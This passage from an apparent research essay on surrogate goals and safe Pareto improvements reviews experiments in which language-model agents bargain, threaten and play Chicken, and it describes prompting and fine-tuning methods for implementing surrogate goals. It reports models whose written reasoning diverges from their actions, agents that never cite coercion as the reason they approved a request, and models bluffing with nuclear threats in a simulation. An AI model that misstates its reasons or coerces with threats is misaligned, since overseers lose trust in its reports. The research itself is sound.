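The game measured success by territory. Each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory automatically, and nothing obliged the opponent to stop after the concession. The scenario descriptions also discouraged concessions. In one, allies had warned that they would reassess their security commitments if the player backed down. In another,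 the players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A competent player would refuse to concede under these instructions and rules, so a model's refusal is little evidence of how it would advise David to answer ScamCo.

The threats also differ from Alice's. Carrying out a threat only costs Alice money, but in Payne's game it usually won territory for the side that did it, although it wore down both sides' forces. Even a threat to destroy the opponent's cities counted as an aggressive action that gained territory, whether or not the opponent gave way. The target therefore cannot assume that conceding will prevent the attack.

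The 27% also does not measure how much the threats achieved. Models often changed their level of aggression from one turn to the next, so some of the 77 cases of de-escalation would have happened anyway. Payne does not compare the 27% with how often models de-escalated when nobody had made a threat. The true effect could be close to zero, or even negative if threats provoked opponents that would otherwise have de-escalated.

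The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Payne's simulation, Project Kahn, among the settings where it may test whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. To test surrogate goals in the game, researchers would have to add threats that hurt the side that carries them out and concessions that reliably end the dispute.

### What models write about a threat and what they do

Payne's simulation is more useful on credibility, since the models wrote down their judgements and constantly referred to credibility in them. Claude Sonnet 4, playing against GPT-5.2, wrote that its opponent's nuclear threats were bluffs because weaker actions had repeatedly followed them. GPT-5.2 had earned a reputation for bluffing in the games without a deadline. It made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, against Claude's 34, and often failed to carry them out. Claude's actions, by contrast, went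 beyond its declared intentions 60% to 70% of the time once it had reached the nuclear levels.

Claude's threats preceded de-escalation 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27%, although opponents described the two models very differently. If opponents had acted on these judgements, Claude's threats should have worked better. However, Claude made only 34 threats, so a real difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. The two models also faced different opponents, since each mostly threatened models other than itself. Payne observes that the few successful attempts at deterrence came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

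Credible threats could also make matters worse. When Claude played against itself, both sides rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as credible, but that game ran the full 40 turns without a decisive result. Each pairing was a single game, which is enough to show that a model can believe a threat without yielding to it.

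The models' choices also differed from their written reasoning in other ways. In a game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent was probably interpreting restraint as weakness, but it continued to show restraint. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but threatened to destroy cities in the same turn. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a threat and lost to the strike. Claude did follow its written reasoning on all-out nuclear war. It explained why it would threaten such a war without starting one, and it never started one.

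Payne designed the procedure so that each model gave its assessment before making its decision, with the assessment included in the input for that decision. The model therefore could not have written the assessment to justify a choice made in an earlier step, though this does not establish that the assessment determined the choice.

Ordinary bargaining shows a similar gap. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents described these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers influenced the final agreements more than each side's preferences did. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

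A model can also leave a threat out of its explanation. In experiments by Smith and colleagues where the threatened agent was reviewing a request, agents that approved it never gave the threat as their reason, although coercion raised approval rates somewhat overall. Bob's developer therefore has to count how often the agent concedes to each kind of threat, because reading its reasoning about advertisements and burnt money cannot confirm that it treats them equally. The reasoning might discuss both threats in the same terms while the concession rates differ, or mention neither while the rates match.

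### A rate that depends on the situation

The developer must also decide under what conditions to count them. Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table shows wins against other models and the average level of aggression, on a scale where 100 is all-out conventional war and 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons.

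| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average aggression without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average aggression with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 was by far the most restrained player in games without a deadline. With a deadline, it became as aggressive as Claude and used nuclear weapons in every game. Payne attributes its usual restraint to training on human feedback, which may have made it reluctant to escalate unless it faced certain defeat, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The scenarios with deadlines also described different crises, which may explain some of the change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaved under one.

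Models also differ in ways that persist across settings. In a 2025 tournament by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Punishing betrayal in such a game works as an unspoken threat. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents and did much worse as a result. GPT-5.2 later showed similar restraint in the crises without a deadline.

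How much an agent concedes also depends on its principal's instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents and had the agents bargain with one another about 120,000 times, over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, with standard instructions reminding it that it could walk away. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less value in them, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. The competition did not test threats separately, but its results suggest that a concession rate measured on a model without a principal's instructions may not apply to Bob's agent once he has told it how to negotiate.

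An agent's concession rate for surrogate threats has to shift along with its rate for default threats. Suppose a deadline lowers the agent's concession rate for advertisements, the default threat, from 70% to 40%, while its rate for burnt money, the surrogate threat, stays at the 70% that the developer measured without a deadline. The surrogate threat is then worth $110 to Alice and the default threat $20, so the surrogate goal could attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

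## Whether models play equivalent games the same way

GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when given a deadline, which is not surprising because a deadline can change what a player stands to gain or lose. But safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) depend on agents choosing matching actions in isomorphic games, even when the words and numbers differ.

### Chicken with a milder crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of Chicken as an example. Two players each choose to dare or to swerve. Each would most like to dare while the other swerves, and if both dare, they crash. (One player also has a strictly dominated third action, which they assume nobody takes.)

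| Original game | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First player dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First player swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players commit to a token game, in which they make symbolic moves and the outcome determines their real actions and payments. This game turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5.

| Substitute game | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
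|---|---|---|
| First player dares | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First player swerves | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the other player dares with probability *d*. In the original game, daring is worth 5 − 14*d* and swerving is worth 3 − 2*d*, which are equal when *d* is 1/6. In the substitute game, daring is worth 5 − 7*d* and swerving is worth 4 − *d*, which are also equal at 1/6. Both games therefore have a mixed equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six.

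The crash is milder in the substitute, but there is also less to gain by daring. If the other player swerves, daring earns 2 more than swerving in the original and 1 more in the substitute. If the other player dares, daring earns 10 less than swerving in the original and 5 less in the substitute. The substitute halves both differences, so the balance of incentives is the same, but a model that responds only to the milder crash will dare more often.

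Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that this does not happen. The following calculation uses their payoffs but is not theirs. If both players dare independently with probability *d*, each expects a payoff of 3 − 12*d*² in the original game and 4 − 6*d*² in the substitute. At *d* = 1/6, each player expects 2.67 in the original.

| How often each player dares in the substitute | Chance of a crash | Each player expects | Change from the original game played at 1/6 |
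|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (no shift) | 3% | 3.83 | +1.17 |
| 30% | 9% | 3.46 | +0.79 |
| 47% | 22% | 2.67 | 0 |
| 60% | 36% | 1.84 | −0.83 |

The players would have to dare nearly three times as often before the agreement stopped paying.

### What an agreement changes

An SPI can change the names of the actions, the size of the payoffs and the story around the game, but it need not change all three. The agreement between the two countries changed the actions and the story but not the representatives' payoffs. Bob's surrogate goal changes only what Alice threatens to do.

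Token games usually change the numbers as well, because the players face the real payoffs of the substitute. Besides the Chicken example, Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a token game for a disputed seaway that multiplies payoffs by 0.6 and adds 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare two versions of Chicken, one with payoffs equal to twice the other's plus 4. They call it plausible that players in many settings play isomorphic games isomorphically, but their argument is about players in general, not trained models.

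### Larger and smaller payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this assumption. Five commercial models each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, listed the penalties and told the model to minimise its total penalty. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. The models made 200,000 decisions in all.

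| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Because ten averages will always differ somewhat by chance, Han and colleagues shuffled the scales among the games 2,000 times. Differences as large as the real ones almost never appeared, so all five models fail the test, though Claude and Qwen fail by much less than Grok.

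These differences probably overstate what would happen in the Chicken example. The largest changes occurred with the smallest penalties, which were fractions, and changes from ordinary to very large penalties followed no consistent pattern. The token games above change payoffs by a factor of about two, not by thousands. Han and colleagues also cannot tell whether the models reacted to low stakes or to the way small numbers are written. If the notation caused the changes, a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing units that keep payoffs in whole numbers, as both versions of Chicken do.

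On the other hand, the best action in Chicken depends on what the opponent does, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Irrelevant features of the text may therefore be more likely to affect a model's choice in Chicken.

The models also responded to larger penalties in different ways. Grok mostly betrayed its copy when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. An earlier, smaller study by much the same group, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4o became more selfish when payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large became more selfish when they grew. No single correction will therefore work for every model. If two parties use different models, the same substitute game could make one agent bolder and the other more timid.

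Some of these shifts look like misunderstandings. Huynh and colleagues observed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with penalties a tenth of the usual size, appeared to maximise its penalties. In the later study, the effect of an instruction also depended on the payoff scale. At the two smallest scales, Gemini cooperated 46 points less when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish, but at the larger scales it cooperated 22 points more. A developer therefore has to test instructions and payoff scales together.

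Alternatively, a model may respond to incentives sensibly but noisily. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four openly available models on all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and strictly ranks the outcomes. Three of the models did not reason before answering, and their choices largely depended on how much better one action did than the other, on average, against an opponent who picks at random. Against such an opponent, swerving is better than daring by an average of 4 in the original Chicken game and 2 in the substitute.

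Ferraz and colleagues always used payoffs from 1 to 4, so applying their result to a change of scale is an extrapolation. But suppose a model's choices follow the logistic curve they fitted, in which the odds of choosing an action depend exponentially on its advantage. A model that dares 17% of the time in the original game will then dare 31% of the time in the substitute. The gain falls from 1.17 to 0.76, so most of it remains. Smaller incentives only move such a model towards choosing both actions equally often, so if it preferred to swerve in the original game, this mechanism can't make it dare more than half the time.

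Every token game above adds a constant to the payoffs, but none of these experiments did. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) shows that if such a constant makes no difference, then wealth has no effect on how people play. Together with a few other conditions, this strong assumption also implies that people behave much as if they were indifferent to risk. It is harmless if the payoffs are utilities, which already include a player's attitude to risk, but more doubtful if they are dollars.

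For example, suppose both players weigh a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain. A crash then counts as −18 in the original game and −4 in the substitute, and the equilibrium rate of daring is 9.5% in the original and 12.5% in the substitute. The players are consistent in treating the two games differently, because the games are not isomorphic by the players' own standards. A developer would have to find out how the agent values money before using dollar payoffs to decide whether two games are equivalent.

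### New labels and a new order

Models can favour an option because of its letter or its place in a list, so even renaming the actions may change how they play. Many experiments on games are poorly designed to detect this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes Snowdrift, another name for Chicken. Its prompts always called swerving A and daring B, and always presented A first, so a model that simply preferred A would have looked cautious. The paper lists this as an unresolved question.

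*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F or Q and X, to label the options in each trial, and randomises the order of the options in every round. This stops a preference for a letter or position from distorting the average cooperation rate. However, this average doesn't show how much the choice varies between labels, which matters for an SPI because the parties will play the substitute game once, with one set of labels.

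*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, many of them versions of Chicken, and lists the order of presentation among the biases behind their poor choices.

Since the moves in a token game have no meaning of their own, the parties could assign the labels at random. A model's preference for the letter A would then be equally likely to make it swerve or dare, and neither party could gain by choosing labels that suited its own agent. But the preference could still cause extra crashes.

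### A different story

The largest effects come from changing the story. In 2023, Lorè and Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four social dilemmas with five different stories, including a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports the cooperation rates for these two stories, read off the published charts, which cover 300 decisions for each combination of model, game and story. In Chicken, cooperating means swerving.

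| Model | Swerves in the business story | Swerves in the story about friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | 14% | 93% |

Two agents that behaved like GPT-4 could end up worse off under the agreement in the Chicken example. If the original dispute were described as one between friends, they would nearly always swerve and get about 3 each. If the substitute were described as a business procedure, they would always crash and get −2 each. If the descriptions were swapped, their payoffs would rise from −9 to about 4, and people would credit the SPI with an improvement that came mostly from the wording. A token game with binding commitments is likely to read more like a contract than a chat, so the harmful case is a real possibility.

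A story about friends, however, suggests that the players care about each other and will meet again, and a sensible person might swerve for those reasons. Oesterheld and Conitzer hold that relevant context belongs in the description of a game, so on their view the two stories may describe different games. The assumption could then still hold, but it would apply to fewer pairs of games, and the parties would have to ensure that the substitute kept any context that mattered.

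These results are also old, since the models date from 2023 or earlier, and summaries of the experiment differ on which model was steadiest. *Framing the Game* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reasoned mainly from the structure of the game, while GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to context. But in the comparison of business and friends, GPT-4's choices changed much more than GPT-3.5's in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, though they did not change at all in a game where cooperation was plainly best for everyone. GPT-4's sensitivity to the story apparently depended on whether the players' interests conflicted, as they do in any game that needs an SPI.

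Newer models still differ greatly in how they handle Chicken. In the 379 Chicken scenarios of *GT-HarmBench*, they chose the best result for the two players combined 77% of the time on average, ranging from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When Cobben and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of scenarios, most models' scores hardly changed, so the differences between models are not noise. But the scenarios differed in both story and payoffs, so we can't tell from these scores how much the story alone affected a given model's choices.

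### Whether reasoning makes models steadier

A model that works out the incentives before it answers should be less affected by labels and wording, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the experiment by Ferraz and colleagues, GPT-OSS, which reasons before choosing, played closer to equilibrium than the other three models. Its play also got worse much more slowly as the games became more complex. The correlation between complexity and choosing the recommended action was −0.18 for GPT-OSS and about −0.4 for the others. In games with two equilibria, copies of GPT-OSS coordinated on one of them in 44% to 56% of pairings, compared with 17% to 33% for copies of the other models.

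This is evidence of skill, not of consistency. Ferraz and colleagues presented each game in four forms to balance out layout effects, then averaged the results, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-OSS gave the same answer in all four. A skilled player can also be inconsistent in Chicken without making a mistake, because always daring and always swerving are each good strategies against some opponents. If a model reasons its way to one equilibrium in the original game and the other in the substitute, it plays well in both games but breaks the outcome correspondence.

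Asking an ordinary model to explain its reasoning can even increase its bias towards options in a particular position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this bias in four models making economic choices. With a chain of thought, the estimate for Llama 3.1 rose from 0.17 to 2.63, where zero means no bias. It also rose for Ministral 3 and Gemma 2, and for Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. These models have only eight or nine billion parameters, and the choices did not involve another player. Larger models trained to reason may do better, but there seems to be no published comparison of the same model with and without reasoning on pairs of isomorphic games.

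### How much inconsistency the parties can tolerate

A defender of SPIs can accept all of this and still argue that small shifts don't matter, and the calculation for Chicken partly supports this. If the players dare with probability *d*₀ in the original and *d*₁ in the substitute, both gain on average as long as *d*₁² is less than 1/6 + 2*d*₀². Players who never dared in the original could dare up to 41% of the time in the substitute and still gain. Players who dared more than 65% of the time in the original would gain even if they always crashed in the substitute.

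For players who start at 1/6, the limit is a rise of about 30 points. Of the five models that Han and colleagues tested, only Grok shifted by more than that, and only across a far wider range of scales than an SPI would need. If GPT-5.4 Nano's largest difference, 24 points, carried over to Chicken, each player would still gain 0.33. A shift as large as the one that a change of story caused in GPT-4 would far exceed the limit.

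Suppose instead that only the first player's agent becomes bolder in the substitute game, while the second player's agent still dares one time in six. The first player's expected payoff stays at 3.83 however bold the agent becomes, but the second player's falls by 0.02 for each percentage point added to the first agent's probability of daring. Once the first agent dares more than 75% of the time, the second player would have done better in the original game. A party that foresees this has a reason to pick a model that happens to become bolder in token games, or at least no reason to fix one that does.

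Averages also don't show how unevenly the benefits are spread. The substitute adds 7 to each player's payoff from a crash, but a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 in both games. A party that is confident of winning the original game therefore expects no gain to offset the risk that the substitute will produce a different winner. Even a 1% chance of that makes the agreement a bad deal in that party's view.

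An SPI is meant to spare the parties from weighing probabilities, but they have to weigh them again if they must estimate how much their agents' behaviour will shift. An agreement can still be worthwhile if an agent is imperfectly consistent, but the parties then need to judge it by evidence about that agent instead of by the structure of the game.

### A direct test

An experimenter could easily collect such evidence by giving a model the original Chicken game and a series of substitutes that each change one thing: new labels, halved payoffs, payoffs with 2.5 added, and a new story. A final version would change everything at once, as a real agreement might. Without the single-change versions, the experimenter could not trace a shift in play to its cause, and might mistake two biases that cancel out for consistency. Each version should use randomly drawn labels in random order, but the experimenter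 should report the results for each labelling as well as the average.

The test has to compare probabilities rather than single answers. If a model dares about one time in six, the experimenter needs roughly 260 answers per version to reliably detect a rise of ten percentage points, and nearly 1,000 to detect a rise of five. Running the original game in two separate batches would show how much the rate varies when nothing has changed.

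The test also needs a pair of games that are not equivalent because, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, a model can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the game. The Snowdrift game in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* is a useful control. It has the same payoffs as the original Chicken game, except that a crash carries no penalty. Here the milder crash changes the incentives and raises the equilibrium rate of daring from 1/6 to 2/3. A good agent should dare more often in Snowdrift than in the original game, but no more often in the substitute.

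Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also propose a consistency score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The score is 1 when the model behaves identically in both versions and 0 when its choices are completely different. GPT-4's swing between the two stories in Chicken scores about 0.04. But a rise in daring from 17% to 47%, which eliminates the benefit of the substitute, still scores 0.92. The score also does not reflect the direction of the shift. For an SPI, it is more informative to calculate each player's expected payoff from the measured rates, separately for each role and each pairing of models.

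Finally, the experimenter should vary what the model knows about the arrangement. In some trials the model would see only the substitute game, and in others it would also see the original game and the agreement that links them. The experimenter should also ask what the model expects its opponent to do, since Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players' beliefs carry over along with their choices. Even if a milder crash would not lead the model itself to dare more often, the model may swerve more often if it expects the milder crash to embolden its opponent.

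If the model is consistent only when it sees the substitute game by itself, its developer could show it nothing else. The developer could even restate the substitute with the original game's labels and payoffs, so that the model receives the same text in both cases. But the other party would have to trust that the developer had done this, and the model would be bargaining without knowing the true stakes.

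## Four ways to build a surrogate goal into a language model

In one of their four surrogate-goal methods, Oesterheld and colleagues use program code to turn a threat to burn money into an ordinary threat. The model that decides how to respond sees only the ordinary threat, so the new wording can't change its choice. A variant uses a specially trained translator. The other two methods are a single prompt that explains the surrogate goal and fine-tuning that teaches the model to respond correctly by itself.

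### The scenario and the standard prompt

All four methods work on the same set of scenarios, including one in which ScamCo demands that David buy an entry in its business directory. In the full text, David has already declined once, and he knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours about his restaurant. ScamCo then phones him and threatens either to spend that sum on rumours or to burn the money.

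The published scenario has placeholders instead of amounts, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the rumours would cost ScamCo $1,000, and a model without a surrogate goal buys the entry in 20% of its answers to the default threat. Each method then has to make the model buy the entry in 20% of its answers when the threat is to burn $1,000.

GPT-4 wrote each scenario as a short program that prints a shared context followed by one of several threats, so the versions differ mainly in the threatened act. People reviewed every scenario twice and corrected most of them. Because the context is shared, David's knowledge of the rumours appears even in the version where ScamCo threatens to burn money. This makes the task easier, since the prompt reveals what ScamCo would otherwise have threatened. If Alice threatened to burn $100 and never mentioned advertisements, Bob's agent would have to guess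 what she would otherwise have threatened.

To measure the default behaviour, the researchers used a standard prompt in two versions, one of which asks for a chain of thought. The model must maximise expected utility for its user alone. It must always give in to highly effective threats and never to threats that would not harm the user.

The prompt's examples of threats to ignore include one from an agent that says it will waste its resources on useless actions. ScamCo's threat to burn $1,000 is almost exactly this, so the surrogate goal has to override an instruction the model has already received.

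### A single prompt

The simplest method puts a second set of instructions before the standard prompt and gives it priority wherever the two conflict. These instructions briefly explain surrogate goals, much as Baumann did. They then tell the model to treat the prospect of a threatener burning $1,000 of their own money exactly like the prospect of the threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user. The model should ignore that burning the money would not hurt the user, and should behave as usual in every other situation.

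About twenty short examples show when the new instructions apply. They apply if someone threatens to set his own savings on fire unless the user obeys, but not if he threatens to spend the money on ice cream. They also don't apply if someone burns money without demanding anything, or if a letter containing $1,000 catches fire. In one example, Alice could sue the user for copyright infringement but threatens to burn $20,000 instead. The model should respond as though she had threatened to spend $20,000 on the lawsuit.

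For David, the model must recognise the threat, work out that $1,000 would have paid for rumours, and decide as if the rumours were coming, all in one answer and although it has just read that they are not. It also has no record of how often it would have bought the entry under the default threat.

The examples teach the model to classify threats, but none shows a complete decision. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that such complete examples, known as few-shot examples, are hard to write here.

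One difficulty is that the correct behaviour is random. To show a 20% concession rate, a developer could include five answers to ScamCo's threat, with the model buying the entry in one of them. They could also include one answer to each of many threats and rely on the model to infer the rates. Neither is an established use of few-shot prompting.

The correct behaviour also depends on the model. If another model bought David's entry 60% of the time by default, its prompt would need different examples. The developer would have to sample each model's answers before writing its prompt, and chance variation in those samples would affect the prompt. A model that nearly always gives the same answer might need fewer examples per scenario than one whose answers vary.

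Examples with a chain of thought would also need to include exemplary reasoning, and it is unclear what that should be. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to teaching a model to predict elections without knowing what a good prediction looks like. They think the most natural reasoning would identify the surrogate threat, translate it into a default threat and respond to that, all in one answer. They left this version out because they wanted the single prompt to differ more from their three-step method. As a result, their experiment cannot separate the benefit of dividing the task into steps from the benefit of running the steps in separate contexts.

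### Three steps in separate contexts

The three-step method calls a model up to three times, each time with a fresh context (the text the model receives in that call).

| Step | What the model receives | What it returns for David |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A checklist, some examples and ScamCo's threat to burn $1,000 | "Detected" |
| Translate | Instructions for rewriting, some examples and the same threat | The same scenario, with ScamCo threatening to spend $1,000 on rumours |
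| Respond | The standard prompt and the rewritten scenario | Buy the entry (20%) or ignore the demand (80%) |

In the detection step, the model fills in a short form. It states whether the text contains a coercive threat, what the threat is, whether it involves burning money, and whether the money belongs to the threatener. It answers "detected" only if all the conditions hold. The prompt specifies literal banknotes because some models in early trials took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to some pointless threats.

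If the model detects no such threat, the code skips the translation and passes the original text to the final step. Otherwise, the model rewrites the scenario so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more intuitive threat. It must repeat everything else word for word, including any information about whether the threatener is bluffing. In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless her publisher increases her promotion budget. In the translation, she threatens to leave the publisher at the same cost to herself. If the model cannot do the translation, it must return the text unchanged.

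Neither set of instructions mentions surrogate goals. Detecting a particular kind of threat and rewriting it are ordinary text-processing tasks. They should be closer to what the model learned in training than answering one prompt as it would have answered another.

The final call mentions neither the surrogate threat nor surrogate goals. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model therefore responds to ScamCo's threat to burn money exactly as it would to the threat of rumours. A single chain of thought with the same steps could not guarantee this, because the threat to burn money would still be in the model's context when it decided. The model might refuse because it knew that David would not be harmed. The explanation of surrogate goals might also lead it to imitate game theory texts and decide as the players in them do.

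The separation helps with two problems from earlier sections. If a deadline or a new instruction from Bob makes his agent less willing to give in to advertisements, its response to burnt money changes by the same amount, because the same model answers both threats under the same prompt. The responding model also has no reason to bargain harder on the grounds that burnt money is harmless, because it is not told that anyone threatened to burn money. But Bob does know about that threat, and he can still write a tougher standard prompt.

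Missed threats weaken this method. Suppose the first two steps work for 95% of Alice's threats to burn money, and the agent refuses the rest as pointless. An agent that gives in to 70% of advertisement threats will then give in to only 66.5% of threats to burn money. The surrogate threat is worth $99.50 to Alice, less than the $110 she can expect from an advertisement threat, so she will make the advertisement threat.

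Bob could compensate by having the translator inflate the amounts. With a 5% failure rate, the translator would have to treat burning about $68 as spending $100 on advertisements before Alice preferred burning the money. One extra line in the translation prompt would implement this, which corresponds to a value of about 1.5 for the cost ratio in the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition of concession equivalence. Oesterheld and colleagues kept the amounts equal and did not test this.

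False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the detector mistakes a threat to bake pineapple pizzas for a threat to burn money, the translator may rewrite it as a real threat, and the agent may give in to a threat it should have ignored.

The method also relies on the agent having only two possible answers. "Buy the entry" means the same thing whichever threat ScamCo made. But if the agent could write to the police, it would report a rumour-spreading plan that nobody had mentioned. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such cases would need a further step to translate the response back. In a long negotiation, the code would have to do this for every message and keep the translated history consistent.

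### A fine-tuned translator

The translation step requires the most judgement, because the model has to invent the threat that ScamCo would otherwise have made. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning a model for this step alone. Each training example pairs the surrogate version of a scenario with its default version. For example, the model learns to turn a scenario in which ScamCo threatens to burn $1,000 into one in which it threatens to spread rumours.

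They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's commercial service in April 2024. They trained it on 71 of their 101 scenarios, chosen at random, in a single pass and kept the other 30 for testing. The prompt was the same as the ordinary translator's but without the worked examples, which the training replaced.

Training the translator doesn't change the responding model, so it cannot alter how the agent responds to real threats. It can only improve or worsen the text that reaches the last step. But the training data consist of correct pairs of threats, which a developer can write only if each surrogate threat has an obvious counterpart.

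### Fine-tuning the whole response

The remaining method teaches a model to respond to surrogate threats directly, without any translation. Let *F* be the model, with θ₀ its original parameters and θ its parameters during training. Let *x*_d be a default threat and *x*_s the matching surrogate threat. The developer first measures the original concession rate,

*y* = P(*F*_θ₀(*x*_d) = give in),

and then adjusts θ to minimise

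*D*(P(*F*_θ(*x*_s) = give in), *y*) + *D*(P(*F*_θ(*x*_d) = give in), *y*),

where *D* is some measure of distance, such as the squared difference. For David, *y* is 20%. The first term pulls the concession rate for burnt money towards 20%, and the second keeps the rate for rumours where it was. The second term is optional in the formulation by Oesterheld and colleagues, but without it, training could change how the agent handles real threats.

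The researchers could not train a model this way because the developers of most leading models do not reveal output probabilities, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only pairs of inputs and desired outputs, not target probabilities. They tried to approximate the target probabilities by repeating a prompt with different one-word answers in the right proportions, but the service returned invalid training losses and they could not find out why.

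Chain of thought causes a more basic problem, which full access would not remove. A model can reach the decision to buy David's entry through an enormous number of lines of reasoning. Calculating the exact probability of that decision would require adding up the probabilities of all of them, and training would also require knowing how that sum changes with each parameter.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore trained on samples. They paired surrogate threats with written answers, each containing reasoning and a final decision. If one in five of the answers paired with ScamCo's threat to burn money ends with a decision to buy the entry, a model that learns to imitate them should buy it about 20% of the time. They tried three sources of answers, which they call variants A, B and C.

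| Variant | Model that wrote the answers | Threat it was answering | Surrogate-goal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-3.5, the model to be trained | Rumours | None |
| B | GPT-4, a stronger model | Rumours | None |
| C | GPT-4 | Burning $1,000 | Present when GPT-4 wrote the answers, during training and in use |

In variants A and B, the training answers do not match the threats. For example, GPT-3.5 is given a threat by ScamCo to burn $1,000, but is trained to imitate an answer that weighs the damage rumours would do to David's restaurant. Oesterheld and colleagues expected this mismatch to confuse the model, but the training worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the two versions of the threat are so similar. In variant C, the answers discuss surrogate goals explicitly, so the reasoning fits the threat. But the model then also needs the surrogate-goal prompt when it is used, which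 makes the method a mixture of prompting and fine-tuning.

The training data for all three variants also included default threats, to keep the model's response to them steady, and pointless threats paired only with refusals, without which the model might have learned that the content of a threat doesn't matter. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They made only one pass through the data because longer training caused overfitting. A fourth run, D, used the same source of answers as B but trained only on scenarios where carrying out the default threat would be immoral, for instance by causing physical harm or spreading falsehoods. The test scenarios contained no such threats.

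### Getting the proportions right

Variant A needs no correction, because its answers come from GPT-3.5, the model whose behaviour the developer wants to copy. GPT-4 gives in at different rates, so variants B and C need a correction to match GPT-3.5's rates. Oesterheld and colleagues used undersampling, which means discarding answers of the more common kind until the proportions are right.

Suppose GPT-4 answers the threat to burn $1,000 twenty times and buys David's entry in 12 of the answers. The target is 20%. The developer keeps all 8 refusals and looks for the number of purchases, *k*, that makes up a fifth of the total. With *N* refusals and a target rate *p*, the condition is *k*/(*k* + *N*) = *p*, which gives

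*k* = *pN*/(1 − *p*).

With *N* = 8 and *p* = 0.2, *k* is 2. The developer keeps 2 of the 12 purchases and discards the rest. If GPT-4 bought the entry too rarely, the developer would keep every purchase and discard refusals in the same way.

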